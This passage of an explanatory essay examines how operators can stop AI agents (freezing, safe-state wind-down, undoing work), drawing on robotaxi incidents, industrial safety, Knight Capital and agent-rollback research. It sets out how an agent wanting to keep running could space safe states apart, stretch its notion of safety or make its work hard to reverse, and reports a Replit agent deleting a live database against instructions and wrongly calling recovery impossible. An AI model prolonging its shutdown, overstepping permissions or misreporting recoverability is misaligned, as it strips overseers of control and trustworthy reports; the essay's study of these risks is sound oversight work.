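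At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in the Chinese city of Wuhan began receiving reports that robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, were blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global (2026), which described the disruption as fleet-wide. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more, and that police blamed a "system failure" whose cause they were still investigating. Nobody was hurt. The passengers could open their doors, but GDN Online reported that some were reluctant to step out into heavy traffic.

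About a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, blocked by crowds, traffic and closed roads. Some sat there until their batteries ran out, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, and tow trucks had to remove several vehicles. This was a milder version of what happened at Nantes. The cars drained their batteries while standing still, so they became harder to move the longer they waited.

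Waymo has also suspended its service several times, including in six cities in May, as Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reported. The latest suspension in San Francisco came on 18 November, after cars stopped in flooded streets and blocked intersections, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* (2026). Suspending the service leaves people looking for another way home, but unlike a freeze, it needn't leave a car in the middle of an intersection.

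### Databases that wait for a halted coordinator

Stopping can also cause trouble even when nothing moves or runs down. Suppose the hospital's agent is transferring one patient's medication orders. The old database must delete them and the new one must add them, and either both changes must happen or neither. *Two-phase commit* is a standard procedure for ensuring this. One program, called the coordinator, runs the procedure, and here that program is the agent.

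1. The coordinator asks each database whether it can make its change. Each one prepares the change, saves it so that a crash won't lose it, locks the records involved so that nobody else can alter them, and answers yes or no.
2. If every answer is yes, the coordinator records a decision to go ahead and tells the databases to make their changes. If any answer is no, it tells them all to abandon the transfer. The databases then release their locks.

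Once a database has answered yes, it can't complete or cancel the transfer on its own. Suppose the agent freezes after both databases have answered yes but before either has received the decision. If the old database deleted the orders and the new one then cancelled the transfer, the patient would have no orders. If the old database kept them and the new one completed the transfer, the patient would have two lists, and a doctor might update only one. So both databases keep the orders locked until they receive the decision. The orders are intact, but no one can change a dose, and on some systems no one can read it either.

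The databases can sometimes finish the transaction by contacting each other. If one answered no or has already received the decision, the other can act on that. If both answered yes and neither has received a decision, the standard rules make them wait, because the coordinator may already have recorded one. An administrator can force each database to commit or cancel, but the two may then end up with different outcomes. A variant called three-phase commit adds another round of messages so that the databases can finish if the coordinator crashes, but it is slower and can still go wrong if the network splits into parts that can't reach each other.

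After an ordinary crash, someone restarts the coordinator, which reads its own record and finishes the job. Restarting is awkward if the coordinator is an agent that the operator froze because they don't trust it. The hospital can avoid this problem by having an ordinary database program coordinate transfers, with the agent only requesting them. The operator can then freeze the agent, and the program still completes any transfer already under way.

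The dangerous interval in a two-phase commit normally lasts a fraction of a second, so a freeze at a random moment will rarely happen during it. Such a freeze becomes likely only if the agent spends much of its time partway through these commits or leaves one open for an hour.

### A car on a winding road

Some tasks have almost no good moment to freeze. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing results in a crash.

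They wanted to stop agents from doing incidental damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Their method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward based on how many future situations its action puts out of reach, compared with doing nothing. They define doing nothing as an action with the same effect as turning the agent off for that step, which amounts to a very short freeze. On the winding road, this comparison is nearly useless because doing nothing causes a crash, which puts so much out of reach that almost any other damage looks acceptable beside it.

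The method also has to deal with delayed damage. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase breaks only when it reaches the end. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two imagined futures, one in which the agent does nothing from now on and one in which it started doing nothing a step earlier. The vase breaks only in the first, so the method penalizes the agent for putting it on the belt, and in effect for making a freeze more harmful.

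A penalty of this kind discourages an agent from entering a fragile intermediate state but does little to make it leave quickly. The agent driving the car is penalized when it first gets up to speed, because freezing has just become dangerous. After that, freezing now and freezing a moment ago would both lead to a crash, so staying on the road adds little or no further penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties on small grid worlds and didn't claim a complete solution.

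The practical way to stop a car is to steer it to the side of the road first, which a strict freeze doesn't allow. Many machines similarly use a controlled stop, which keeps the power on until the moving parts are at rest.

### How batch size and timing change the operator's decision

An agent trying to run longer can't do anything about a freeze once the operator has asked for it, but it can influence beforehand how much of its time it spends in states where a freeze would be harmful.

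Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients and the agent moves their orders in ten batches of 100. Each hour it copies one batch for 50 minutes, then waits ten minutes while a pharmacist checks the result. Freezing it during the copying causes 60 units of harm, because staff have to work out which system to trust for each of 100 patients. Freezing it between batches causes 5 units. As before, the operator expects 40 units of harm from letting the agent continue.

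If the operator has to decide on the spot and knows the agent is mid-batch, they will leave it running, because 40 is less than 60. Between batches, they will freeze it, because 5 is less than 40.

The operator might do better by waiting for the batch to finish. Suppose eight hours of work remain and the 40 units of harm would build up evenly, at 5 an hour. Waiting 50 minutes would add about 4 units to the 5 from the stop itself, for a total of about 9. But if the agent were moving all the patients in a single batch, waiting for the batch to end would mean letting the agent finish the job. Under these assumptions, waiting is worthwhile only if the batch will end within seven hours. At that point, the 35 units accumulated plus 5 from the stop would equal the 40 from continuing.

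Harm often builds up unevenly, and one wrong dose could kill someone in the next ten minutes. The operator also has to know when the batch ends. If they learn this only from the agent, the agent has some control over when the operator asks it to stop.

An operator who can't tell whether the agent is mid-batch has to go by averages. If the agent spends a fraction *f* of its time mid-batch, a freeze at a random moment costs

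60*f* + 5(1 − *f*) = 5 + 55*f*.

This exceeds 40 when *f* is more than 7/11, or about 64 per cent. The agent in the example is mid-batch for 50 minutes of every hour, so the average for a freeze would be about 51, and the operator would leave the agent running. If the agent spent half of each hour copying and half waiting for checks, the average would be 32.5, and the operator would stop it.

As with caution, an average over the whole job can mislead. An operator who reviews the work only at shift changes needs to know how often the agent is mid-batch at those times.

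The harm from a mid-batch freeze depends on the batch size. Suppose it is 5 units plus 0.55 for each patient in the batch, which gives the original 60 for a batch of 100. With 63 patients or fewer, a freeze always does less harm than the 40 units from continuing. So with batches of 50, the operator would prefer to stop the agent at any moment, without needing to wait or know how far it had got.

Smaller batches take longer, however. If each check takes ten minutes whatever the batch size, going from batches of 100 to batches of 50 adds ten checks, or an hour and 40 minutes. Moving patients one at a time would require about a week of checking. Many careful engineers would choose batches of 100 to save time, but the operator can set a limit of 50 before the work starts and accept the delay.

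### Why an operator might still choose a freeze

The main attraction of a freeze is that it leaves the agent no discretion. The agent doesn't decide what counts as safe, and it gets no wind-down period in which it could make more mistakes if it is faulty, or copy itself elsewhere if it is hostile. Anything it does to make the stop harmful must be in place before the operator orders the stop. This matters most when the operator thinks an intruder has taken over the agent or no longer trusts its reports.

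A freeze is also easy to verify. If a separate program records each of the agent's actions and when it happened, an inspector only has to look for actions after the stop request. Any such action is a violation, though some systems let the agent finish its current step. The inspector doesn't have to judge whether the agent needed another three minutes to tidy up. A freeze also leaves the work as it was, which helps anyone who later has to find out what went wrong or roll the changes back.

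Such a record covers only the agent's own actions, though. It doesn't show whether a program the agent started earlier is still running, or whether the work is safe to leave. A record of the locomotive at Nantes would have shown that the engine stopped at 23:58 and stayed off, as the firefighters intended.

Some freezes are also simple enough for a stranger to trigger. Perez notes that pressing the red button beside an escalator takes no expertise or permission. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Pressing the button would have taken the riders almost no effort, so making a system easy to stop doesn't guarantee that anyone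 will stop it.

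## When stopping means reaching a safe state first: chemical plants, trains and a robotaxi

Freezing some systems does so much damage that no sensible person would do it. A safe-state stop avoids that damage, but it requires letting the system keep acting after someone has asked it to stop. It therefore matters how long the wind-down lasts and who decides that it is over.

### Shutting down a chemical plant

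In some chemical plants, two chemicals react in a tank and give off heat, which cold water flowing around the outside carries away. If someone cut the power to the whole plant, the water pumps would stop, but the chemicals already in the tank would go on reacting. The mixture would get hotter, and because heat speeds up most reactions, it would give off heat even faster. Eventually the pressure could burst the tank. To stop safely, the operators have to shut off the supply of chemicals and keep the water pumps running until the reaction dies down.

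Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown and describes the layers of protection behind it. Operators respond to alarms first. If the problem gets worse, a *safety instrumented system* takes over. Its sensors measure conditions such as temperature and pressure, and when a reading crosses a preset limit, a controller moves valves to bring the plant to a defined safe state. In the tank, it might close the valve that lets chemicals in and open another that lets in emergency cooling water. If this also fails, relief valves let out pressure and physical barriers hold back what escapes.

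Engineers usually design these systems so that a loss of power or signal also pushes the plant towards its safe state. For example, a spring can close a valve as soon as the electricity holding it open fails. On the locomotives at Nantes, by contrast, the air brakes gradually released after the engine stopped.

A shutdown like this takes training, so fewer people can order one. US federal rules assign emergency shutdowns to "qualified operators". After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of the unit order it. In the hospital example, a nurse would probably be the first to notice a wrong dose, but might not know how to halt a transfer of records safely.

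### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories:

- *Category 0* cuts the power immediately.
- *Category 1* brings the machine to rest under control, then cuts the power.
- *Category 2* brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

Category 2 suits a robot arm that has to hold a heavy part in place while someone works on it. But the standard doesn't accept Category 2 as an emergency stop, because a machine that still has power might move again.

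Category 0 is close to a freeze, while categories 1 and 2 are safe-state stops. The difference between categories 1 and 2 also matters for software agents. An agent that closes down its work and then sits idle with its passwords still valid has made something like a category 2 stop, which is convenient if the operator wants it to resume later. If the operator no longer trusts the agent, someone should also revoke its access once the work is safe to leave.

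### The alarm that doesn't stop the train

On modern British trains, Perez explains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who can stop at once or continue to a platform where people can get off safely. Stopping in a tunnel could be the worst thing to do if a carriage is filling with smoke.

Passengers can't easily tell a train that is heading for a safer place from one whose driver hasn't noticed the alarm. In 2013, a motor fault filled a carriage with smoke at Holland Park station on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and couldn't open the doors. About thirteen of them, including some children, climbed out of the ends of the carriages onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers so. Ten years later, around 100 people got themselves off a train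 at Clapham Common in much the same way.

An operator waiting for an agent to close down its work could know just as little about what is happening. It would help if the agent acknowledged the request and estimated when it would finish, although an agent trying to delay the shutdown could do that too. Railways can leave the decision to the driver because they trust the driver, but an AI agent making that decision may itself be the reason the operator wants to stop it.

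### The robotaxi that drove away from the police

On 1 April 2022, San Francisco police approached a driverless Cruise robotaxi because its headlights were off. *Watch a Cruise robotaxi get pulled over by SF police* (Crowe, 2022) describes a bystander's video in which an officer tried the driver's door, found it locked and walked back towards the police car. The robotaxi then drove off, but less than ten seconds later it pulled over and switched on its hazard lights.

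Cruise's first explanation, quoted in Fortune (2022), was that the car had yielded to the police and then pulled over to the nearest safe location, "as intended". The company later told Crowe that the car had first stopped in its lane and that, once the officer was clear of it, Cruise staff directed it to a safer spot across the intersection. Police said that officers reached the car's maintenance team, which took over control, according to Mahoning Matters' *Driverless car is pulled over by cops* (2022). The two accounts leave it unclear whether staff took control before or after the car moved. Police didn't issue a citation.

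Perez examined 1,213 reports of harm involving AI and classed only two, including this one, as cases of a system resisting a stop. The classification makes sense if "stop" means freeze, because the car was standing still with a police officer beside it and then left. But if the car was supposed to reach a safe state, it hadn't finished stopping while it was in a traffic lane, and it obeyed by moving somewhere safer. Cruise's fuller account complicates both readings, because if staff told the car to move, it was following instructions from the company that ran it, and any disagreement was between Cruise and the police.

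The car then went a short distance, pulled over and stayed long enough for three officers to walk around it and look inside. This is evidence that it was not evading the officers. When an AI agent answers a stop request by saying it will stop after one more step, the operator can similarly check whether that step made the work safer to leave and whether the agent stopped after finishing it.

### The robotaxi that pulled over after a collision

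On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. Cruise (2024) later published the investigation it had commissioned, including a reconstruction by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The robotaxi braked, but hit her at 18.6 miles an hour and ran over her with a front wheel. It stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her. Less than a tenth of a second later, it set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching 7.7 miles an hour.

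Exponent traced the second movement to two mistakes. The woman was so close to the front of the car that some of its sensors detected little more than her raised leg, and the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. As a result, it directed the car to pull over in the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop it should have made. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge mislabelled, so the software didn't identify the car's position as a place where it was allowed to stop.

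Remote workers connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving by then. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argues that the car should have waited briefly for their help. He also objects to the industry's term for the state the car was trying to reach, a "minimal risk condition". The term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which may be far from the safest option available.

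Koopman suggests that designers might have wanted the car to move so quickly because the public had harshly criticised robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic. By trying to get out of the road, this car did far more harm than the Waymo cars that caused trouble by staying in it during the 2025 power cut.

The car had stopped, and its software moved it again as a safety measure. Nothing in the investigation suggests that it moved to avoid being stopped. The harm came from letting the system judge its surroundings just after a collision, when its judgement was least reliable. An operator takes a similar risk by stopping an AI agent for making mistakes and then relying on it to close down its work.

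### What the EU's AI Act leaves open

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a "high-risk" AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button, or a similar procedure, that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". High-risk systems include some AI used in hiring, medicine and the running of critical infrastructure.

Perez points out that the Act doesn't define a safe state or explain how a system should reach one. It also doesn't specify who may order a halt, what evidence they need, or what should happen if the halt fails. It sets no limit on how long the wind-down may take, and it doesn't require anyone to weigh the disruption a stop might cause, though some proposed laws would. In practice, the company that supplies the system has to fill many of these gaps through the system's design and instructions for use. A robotaxi company could reasonably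 have decided that the outermost lane was a safe state.

When an agent works through several services, the effect of stopping it also depends on what someone switches off. Perez notes that stopping the AI model prevents new instructions, but programs may still carry out those it has already sent. The hospital's agent could be stopped while a database kept copying doses as the agent had instructed.

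The Act became law in 2024. Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery and medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original timetable may no longer be current.

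### How an agent could lengthen its wind-down

Suppose that the 40 units of harm from the hospital agent's errors build up evenly over the ten-hour move, at 4 an hour. Closing down the work costs 5 units, but the agent can do that only at the end of a batch. If the operator makes a stop request with *w* hours of the current batch left, the total harm from then on is

4*w* + 5.

If each batch takes an hour, this is never more than 9. If the agent moves everyone in a single ten-hour batch, a request at the start leads to 45 units of harm, while letting the agent continue leads to only 40.

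| Length of each batch | Most harm after a stop request | When stopping is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | During the first 8 hours |
| 2 hours | 13 | During the first 8 hours |
| 5 hours | 25 | During the first 5 hours |
| 10 hours | 45 | Never |

Stopping is worthwhile if it prevents more than 5 units of errors, so more than an hour and a quarter of work must remain after the current batch. Longer batches remove the benefit of stopping, because the agent makes the same errors on the way to the safe state that it would have made anyway, but they don't make shutting down more harmful.

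With short batches, a safe-state stop works about as well as waiting for a gap between batches and then freezing the agent, and the operator doesn't need to know when the gap will come. Either does much less harm than freezing the agent partway through a batch of 100 patients, which causes 60 units of harm. But if the operator thinks the agent might do something worse than convert doses wrongly, and expects more than 55 units of harm from it in an hour of wind-down, they should freeze it immediately and accept the 60.

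An agent that wanted to keep running could therefore put its safe states far apart. It could also interpret safety broadly. Suppose the hospital insists on one-hour batches but asks the agent to stop "when it is safe". That might mean when the current batch is complete, or when every patient on the same ward is in the same system, since nurses could easily make mistakes if their patients were split between two systems. Pharmacists work across wards, so perhaps it isn't safe until the whole hospital has moved. An agent that accepts this last argument could take up to ten hours to stop, even though each batch still takes one hour.

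The agent has to choose its batches before anyone asks it to stop, but it can broaden its definition of safety afterwards. In a freeze, it has no chance to do this. The operator may also find it hard to object, because the agent could be right about the nurses. A broad definition could also be a result of training rather than a tactic. If developers reward agents for leaving everything tidy, they might produce agents that always find something else to tidy before they stop.

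The operator's position is worse if only the agent has the information needed to close down the work. If nobody else can tell which lists are half copied, the operator needs the agent's help to stop the agent safely. The agent is then indispensable in one sense, even if the hospital could manage without it once the work was in order.

### Time limits

The simplest remedy is a deadline. The operator might give the agent an hour to wind down, after which a separate program freezes it, whatever state the work is in. An agent working in one-hour batches would always have time to finish its current batch, but not the work for the whole hospital.

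A deadline is much less effective with a ten-hour batch. When the hour ran out, the freeze would interrupt the agent partway through moving 1,000 patients. If an interruption causes 5 units of harm plus 0.55 for each patient in the batch, as assumed earlier, the total would be 555. Few operators would go through with the freeze, and an agent that expected them to extend the deadline would have no reason to hurry. The deadline is credible only if the operator also limits batch size.

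A time limit for reaching a safe state can be too short or too long. A hot reactor may need a long time to cool, and a deadline that cut off its cooling water early would cause the accident it was meant to prevent. According to the investigation that Cruise commissioned, the company's cars could travel up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a safe place to pull over. That limit would have let the car drag the woman at least five times as far as it did.

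### Safe states fixed in advance

The hospital could instead define the safe state before the work starts, as one in which every patient's orders are in exactly one system and an index records which. A separate program could check this without asking the agent. The agent would then have no say in what counts as safe, unless the hospital asked it to write the definition. The hospital might be tempted to do so, since the agent might know the two systems better than anyone on the staff.

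Any definition of a safe state can miss something. Cruise's engineers had decided in advance where their cars could stop, and the outermost lane is a sensible choice unless someone is under the car. Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car locate every nearby pedestrian, including any beneath it, before moving. That check would have covered this case, but designers have to anticipate such conditions, and an unusual accident is likely to involve something they didn't think of.

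The system also has to recognise the safe state when it gets there, which the robotaxi failed to do because of an error in its map. A definition of the safe state that is easy to check may also leave out what matters most. For example, every patient in the hospital could have exactly one correctly indexed list of orders even if half the doses were wrong.

### Safety systems that the agent doesn't control

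Chemical plants normally keep the safety instrumented system separate from the ordinary controls, so that one fault is less likely to disable both. The hospital could similarly use a separate program to close down the agent's work. On a stop request, that program would cut off the agent's access, finish or withdraw any half-copied list, and update the index. The agent couldn't prolong the wind-down because it wouldn't be running it. Perez argues more generally that a stop must depend on controls that the agent can't alter or get around.

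A simple check eventually stopped the robotaxi too. As the car dragged the woman, its left rear wheel turned differently from the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a fault and stopped the car. The check ran on the same car, so it wasn't independent the way a plant's safety system is. But it didn't use the woman's location, so the mistake about the collision didn't affect it.

The check was part of Cruise's scale of responses to faults. A car with a minor fault could finish its trip, while one with a more serious fault pulled over. If its main driving system failed completely, the car stopped quickly in its lane. The less the car could still do reliably, the less it had to do before stopping. An operator could apply the same rule to AI agents, based on how much it trusts them. An agent whose task is merely out of date could get a long wind-down, and one that has been making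 mistakes could get a very short one or none.

Independent systems do nothing until someone or something detects the problem. In 2014, high-pressure alarms went off at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, but the operators blamed a familiar problem with water in the pipes. The actual cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

Attackers can also target the safety system itself. In 2017, investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers designed it to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to bring the plant to a safe state. Perez notes that the investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An agent with access to such controllers could raise the limits that trigger a shutdown.

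Safety systems in chemical plants can be fairly simple because a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure, show a lot about the danger. Half-copied medication orders are harder to judge. A program that could clean up any unfinished batch would need almost as much information about the job as the agent has, and could make the same mistakes. A two-phase commit would make the cleanup much easier, because it moves each patient's list either completely or not at all.

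## When stopping means undoing the work: Knight Capital and reversible software agents

A freeze or a safe-state stop leaves an agent's finished work in place. If that work is wrong, the operator may also want to reverse it, which takes further actions that can themselves go wrong. Knight Capital, a trading firm, made an expensive mistake of this kind in 2012 with software that involved no AI.

### Knight Capital's attempted rollback

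Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a regulatory order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains how SMARS failed on 1 August 2012.

SMARS contained an old feature, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg used a counter to determine when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, to switch the new code on. A technician copying the new code to the eight servers missed one, and nobody checked the work.

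When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending orders long after the customers had their shares.

Knight's staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. But those servers still had the old Power Peg code and were still receiving flagged orders, so they began to fail in the same way as the eighth.

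Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. It bought $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges.

Removing the new code restored the servers' earlier software, which had been harmless only as long as no order carried the flag. Undoing an action can fail in this way whenever something else has changed since. People may also rush to undo it before they know what went wrong. An internal system at Knight had sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

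A freeze would have served Knight better. Disconnecting SMARS from the markets would have left customers waiting and Knight holding whatever it had already bought, but it would have stopped further trades. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

### Undoing work that nobody has seen

Knight could reinstall its old software, but it could not restore share ownership to what it had been before that morning's trades. Database engineers have long distinguished between changes that a system can cancel and changes that need a further action to offset them.

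*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a *transaction* as a group of changes that either all take effect or none do. Until the transaction commits, making its changes final, the database can abort it and restore the old values from a log. This works because the database hides the changes from everyone else until then, so nobody else has acted on them. Gray compares the log to the string that Theseus followed out of the Labyrinth. The string let him retrace his steps but not undo the Minotaur's death, and a log likewise can't undo effects outside the database.

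If the hospital's agent moves one patient's orders in a single transaction, the operator can abort it halfway and the patient's list will be as it was. In principle, the whole ten-hour move could be one transaction, which the operator could cancel at any point. But the database would normally have to lock each order when the agent reached it and keep it locked until the whole move was over, and doctors can't wait that long to change a dose.

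Two long transactions can also *deadlock*, each waiting for records that the other has locked, and the database then has to abort one. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, cite an analysis in which the frequency of deadlocks grows with the fourth power of a transaction's size, so doubling the size would make deadlocks sixteen times as common.

### Sagas and compensating actions

Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed dividing a long task into a series of short transactions, which they called a *saga*. Each step commits as soon as it is done and releases its locks. For each step *T*, a programmer also writes a *compensating transaction* *C* that offsets it. The system then guarantees that it will run either the whole task,

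*T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ*,

or some part of it followed by the compensations in reverse order,

*T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁*.

Compensating for a step means reversing that step's change, not restoring the old value. Suppose 80 people have booked seats on a flight, a saga books one more, and two other customers then book, making 83. If the saga's operator cancels it and the system restores the old figure of 80, the two later customers lose their bookings. The compensating transaction should subtract one, leaving 82.

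Even a correct compensation may leave things different from how they would have been without the original action. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns something to a shop. The shop can refund the money, but the sale may already have prompted it to order more stock and add the customer to a mailing list. Someone has to decide whether to reverse those too.

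A sent message cannot be fully undone, because the recipient may have read it and acted on it. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest sending a second one to explain the problem. A completed trade cannot be fully undone either. Knight could sell the shares it had bought, but only at a price someone would pay, and its own trading had moved the prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10 per cent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Some other traders got better prices than they would have without Knight's trading, and others got worse ones. Knight's later sales did not correct that.

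When compensating transactions are hard to write, Garcia-Molina and Salem also advise programmers to design the task so that users can't abort it. After a crash, the system then always finishes the task and never needs to undo earlier steps. This is sensible for a bank that is adding interest to every account. But if an agent may be making mistakes, this design prevents users from stopping it because its work is hard to undo. An engineer could choose the design without meaning to protect the agent.

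### Rollback for AI agents

Few researchers have built any kind of undo for agents that run for long periods. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. That count includes systems that can only correct the agent's own memory, so even fewer can reverse a payment or a deletion.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) examined 536 tools that agents can use, such as functions for editing a file or issuing a refund. They labelled 333 as changing nothing. Of the other 203, they labelled 115 (57 per cent) irreversible and only 31 fully restorable. These are draft labels, made with AI help. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, again with AI help, he agreed with 75, chose a more severe label for 67 and a milder one for six. The draft labels may therefore overstate how much agents can undo, though a review by one person, who is also an author, isn't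 enough to confirm this.

They also tested undoing an agent's edit after someone else had worked on the same file. Restoring a copy saved before the agent's edit erased the other person's later work in all four trials. A merge, which compares the versions and removes only the agent's edit, kept the later work in all four trials when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the program left the decision to a person. In a test with Git, a system for tracking versions of software, a contributor had saved a newer change on top of the agent's. One common undo command removed the contributor's change from the current version history and left the agent's in.

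*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) argues that a more skilful agent doesn't solve this problem. The paper studies users who change their instructions partway through a task. The loss from adapting is what it takes to compensate for earlier actions plus the value of the abandoned work. Planning can't unsend an email, so the loss depends on which actions the agent has taken and which tools it had. Designers can reduce it by providing tools with reversible effects or postponing irreversible steps.

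They also show that an agent doesn't have to discard all its work. Their method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction and can't simply be reversed, then undoes the work from there. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, its results were about as good as those from starting again, and it wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. They didn't test stop requests, but an operator could limit an undo in the same way. If the hospital's agent moved the names correctly and then converted the doses wrongly, the hospital could keep the names and reverse only the doses.

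*Cordon* (2026) postpones irreversible steps. It groups an agent's actions into one transaction, makes changes to local files reversible, and holds back anything that would reach the outside world, such as an email, until the whole group has passed a check. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) likewise treats an agent's task as a unit that commits only if it meets set conditions. Neither approach suits a task in which the agent has to send an email and read the reply before it can continue.

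It also matters who carries out the undo. If an agent reverses its own work, the operator has to trust it during the wind-down. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and environment together, and gives the agent a memory of the failed attempt so that it can try again. This is useful only if the operator wants the same agent to continue. Other designs rely less on the original agent. STRATUS, as *POLAR* (2026) describes it, uses a separate undo agent to log executed actions and reverse them. *SagaLLM* (2025) records the inputs and outputs of each step, so the system can compensate for a step even if the agent that took it is unavailable. A hospital that had frozen an agent it didn't trust would need a design like this.

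Agents asked to repair their own work may not do it well. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office tasks such as renewing a subscription. In some runs, it cut off the confirmation after an action had taken effect, so the agent received an error message even though the customer had already paid. Agents completed 83.54 per cent of the tasks when nothing went wrong, but recovered correctly in only 46.72 per cent of the cases they could otherwise complete. In 53.33 per cent of trials with a simple policy of trying again, they repeated an action that had already worked.

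The main study used two small Llama models, so these percentages are weak evidence about the best current agents, although commercial models showed the same kind of gap. The study also tested faults rather than stop requests, but anyone undoing a frozen agent's work may face the same uncertainty about whether its last action took effect. The most reliable remedy was outside the agent. Duplicates disappeared on the three tasks where the service could recognise and ignore repeated requests.

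### The Replit agent that called recovery impossible

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had told it to make no changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

The agent then told Lemkin, wrongly by his later account, that he couldn't get the data back. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July, in which he wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway, and "the rollback did work". California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reported that Lemkin couldn't roll back the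 changes, but it also quoted Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that the company had backups.

Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options existed. Nothing in these reports suggests it was trying to protect itself, and describing its own error as permanent reflected badly on it. Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known better, he would have challenged the claim.

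The same mistake could keep an agent's work in place. If an operator asks what it would take to reverse the last three hours of work and is told it can't be done, they may not try. A false estimate would then have the same effect as real entanglement, without the agent having to make its work any harder to undo. The operator can test whether a reversal is possible by restoring a backup onto a separate copy of the system, preferably before the agent starts.

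According to a description quoted in The Stack, Replit's rollback also reverses the user's own later edits and any database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent and kept working for another week, a rollback would have erased that week's work as well. Masad said that Replit had since separated development databases from live ones and was improving its rollback systems.

### Why an agent might mind an undo more than a freeze

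In Clark's formula *d = vL*, undoing an agent's work increases *L*, the agent's loss from an intervention, because it takes away past progress as well as future progress.

Suppose an agent values each hour of a ten-hour job equally. If it is frozen after seven hours, it loses the remaining three, while a complete undo loses it all ten. If there is a one-in-ten chance of a stop at that point, *d* is 0.3 hours for a freeze and 1 hour for an undo. The agent has less to lose from a freeze as the job goes on, and nothing once the job is finished, but it could still lose everything to an undo the following week. A task-driven agent could therefore have a reason to make its work hard to reverse even if it doesn't mind being switched off.

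The difference between freezing a job and undoing it is smaller for an agent that values only finished jobs. Before the job is finished, both leave the agent with nothing it values, unless someone else completes the work. An agent that wants its operator to have correct records may welcome the reversal of a faulty job, especially if it gets another try.

Speed makes an undo harder because more can happen before anyone objects. Knight's software made its 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The order of the steps matters too. If the hospital's agent writes to patients' family doctors before the pharmacists have checked the new doses, an undo can correct the hospital's records but not the letters. Any wrong doses in those letters would make the undo less useful. If some of the letters were right, the undo could also make the records disagree with them, which would create new work for the hospital.

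Other people's reliance on the results may matter most, and it can grow without any further action by the agent. Once doctors start using the new system, they add their own orders, which would be lost if the hospital went back to the old one. None of this is good evidence that the agent intended to make itself hard to shut down, since hospitals want agents that are fast and useful.

Even if an agent's work is hard to undo, the operator can still freeze the agent and leave the work in place. That would satisfy an agent that cared only about preserving its work. The hospital would have stopped the agent, but the wrong doses would remain.

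### When the hospital should revert

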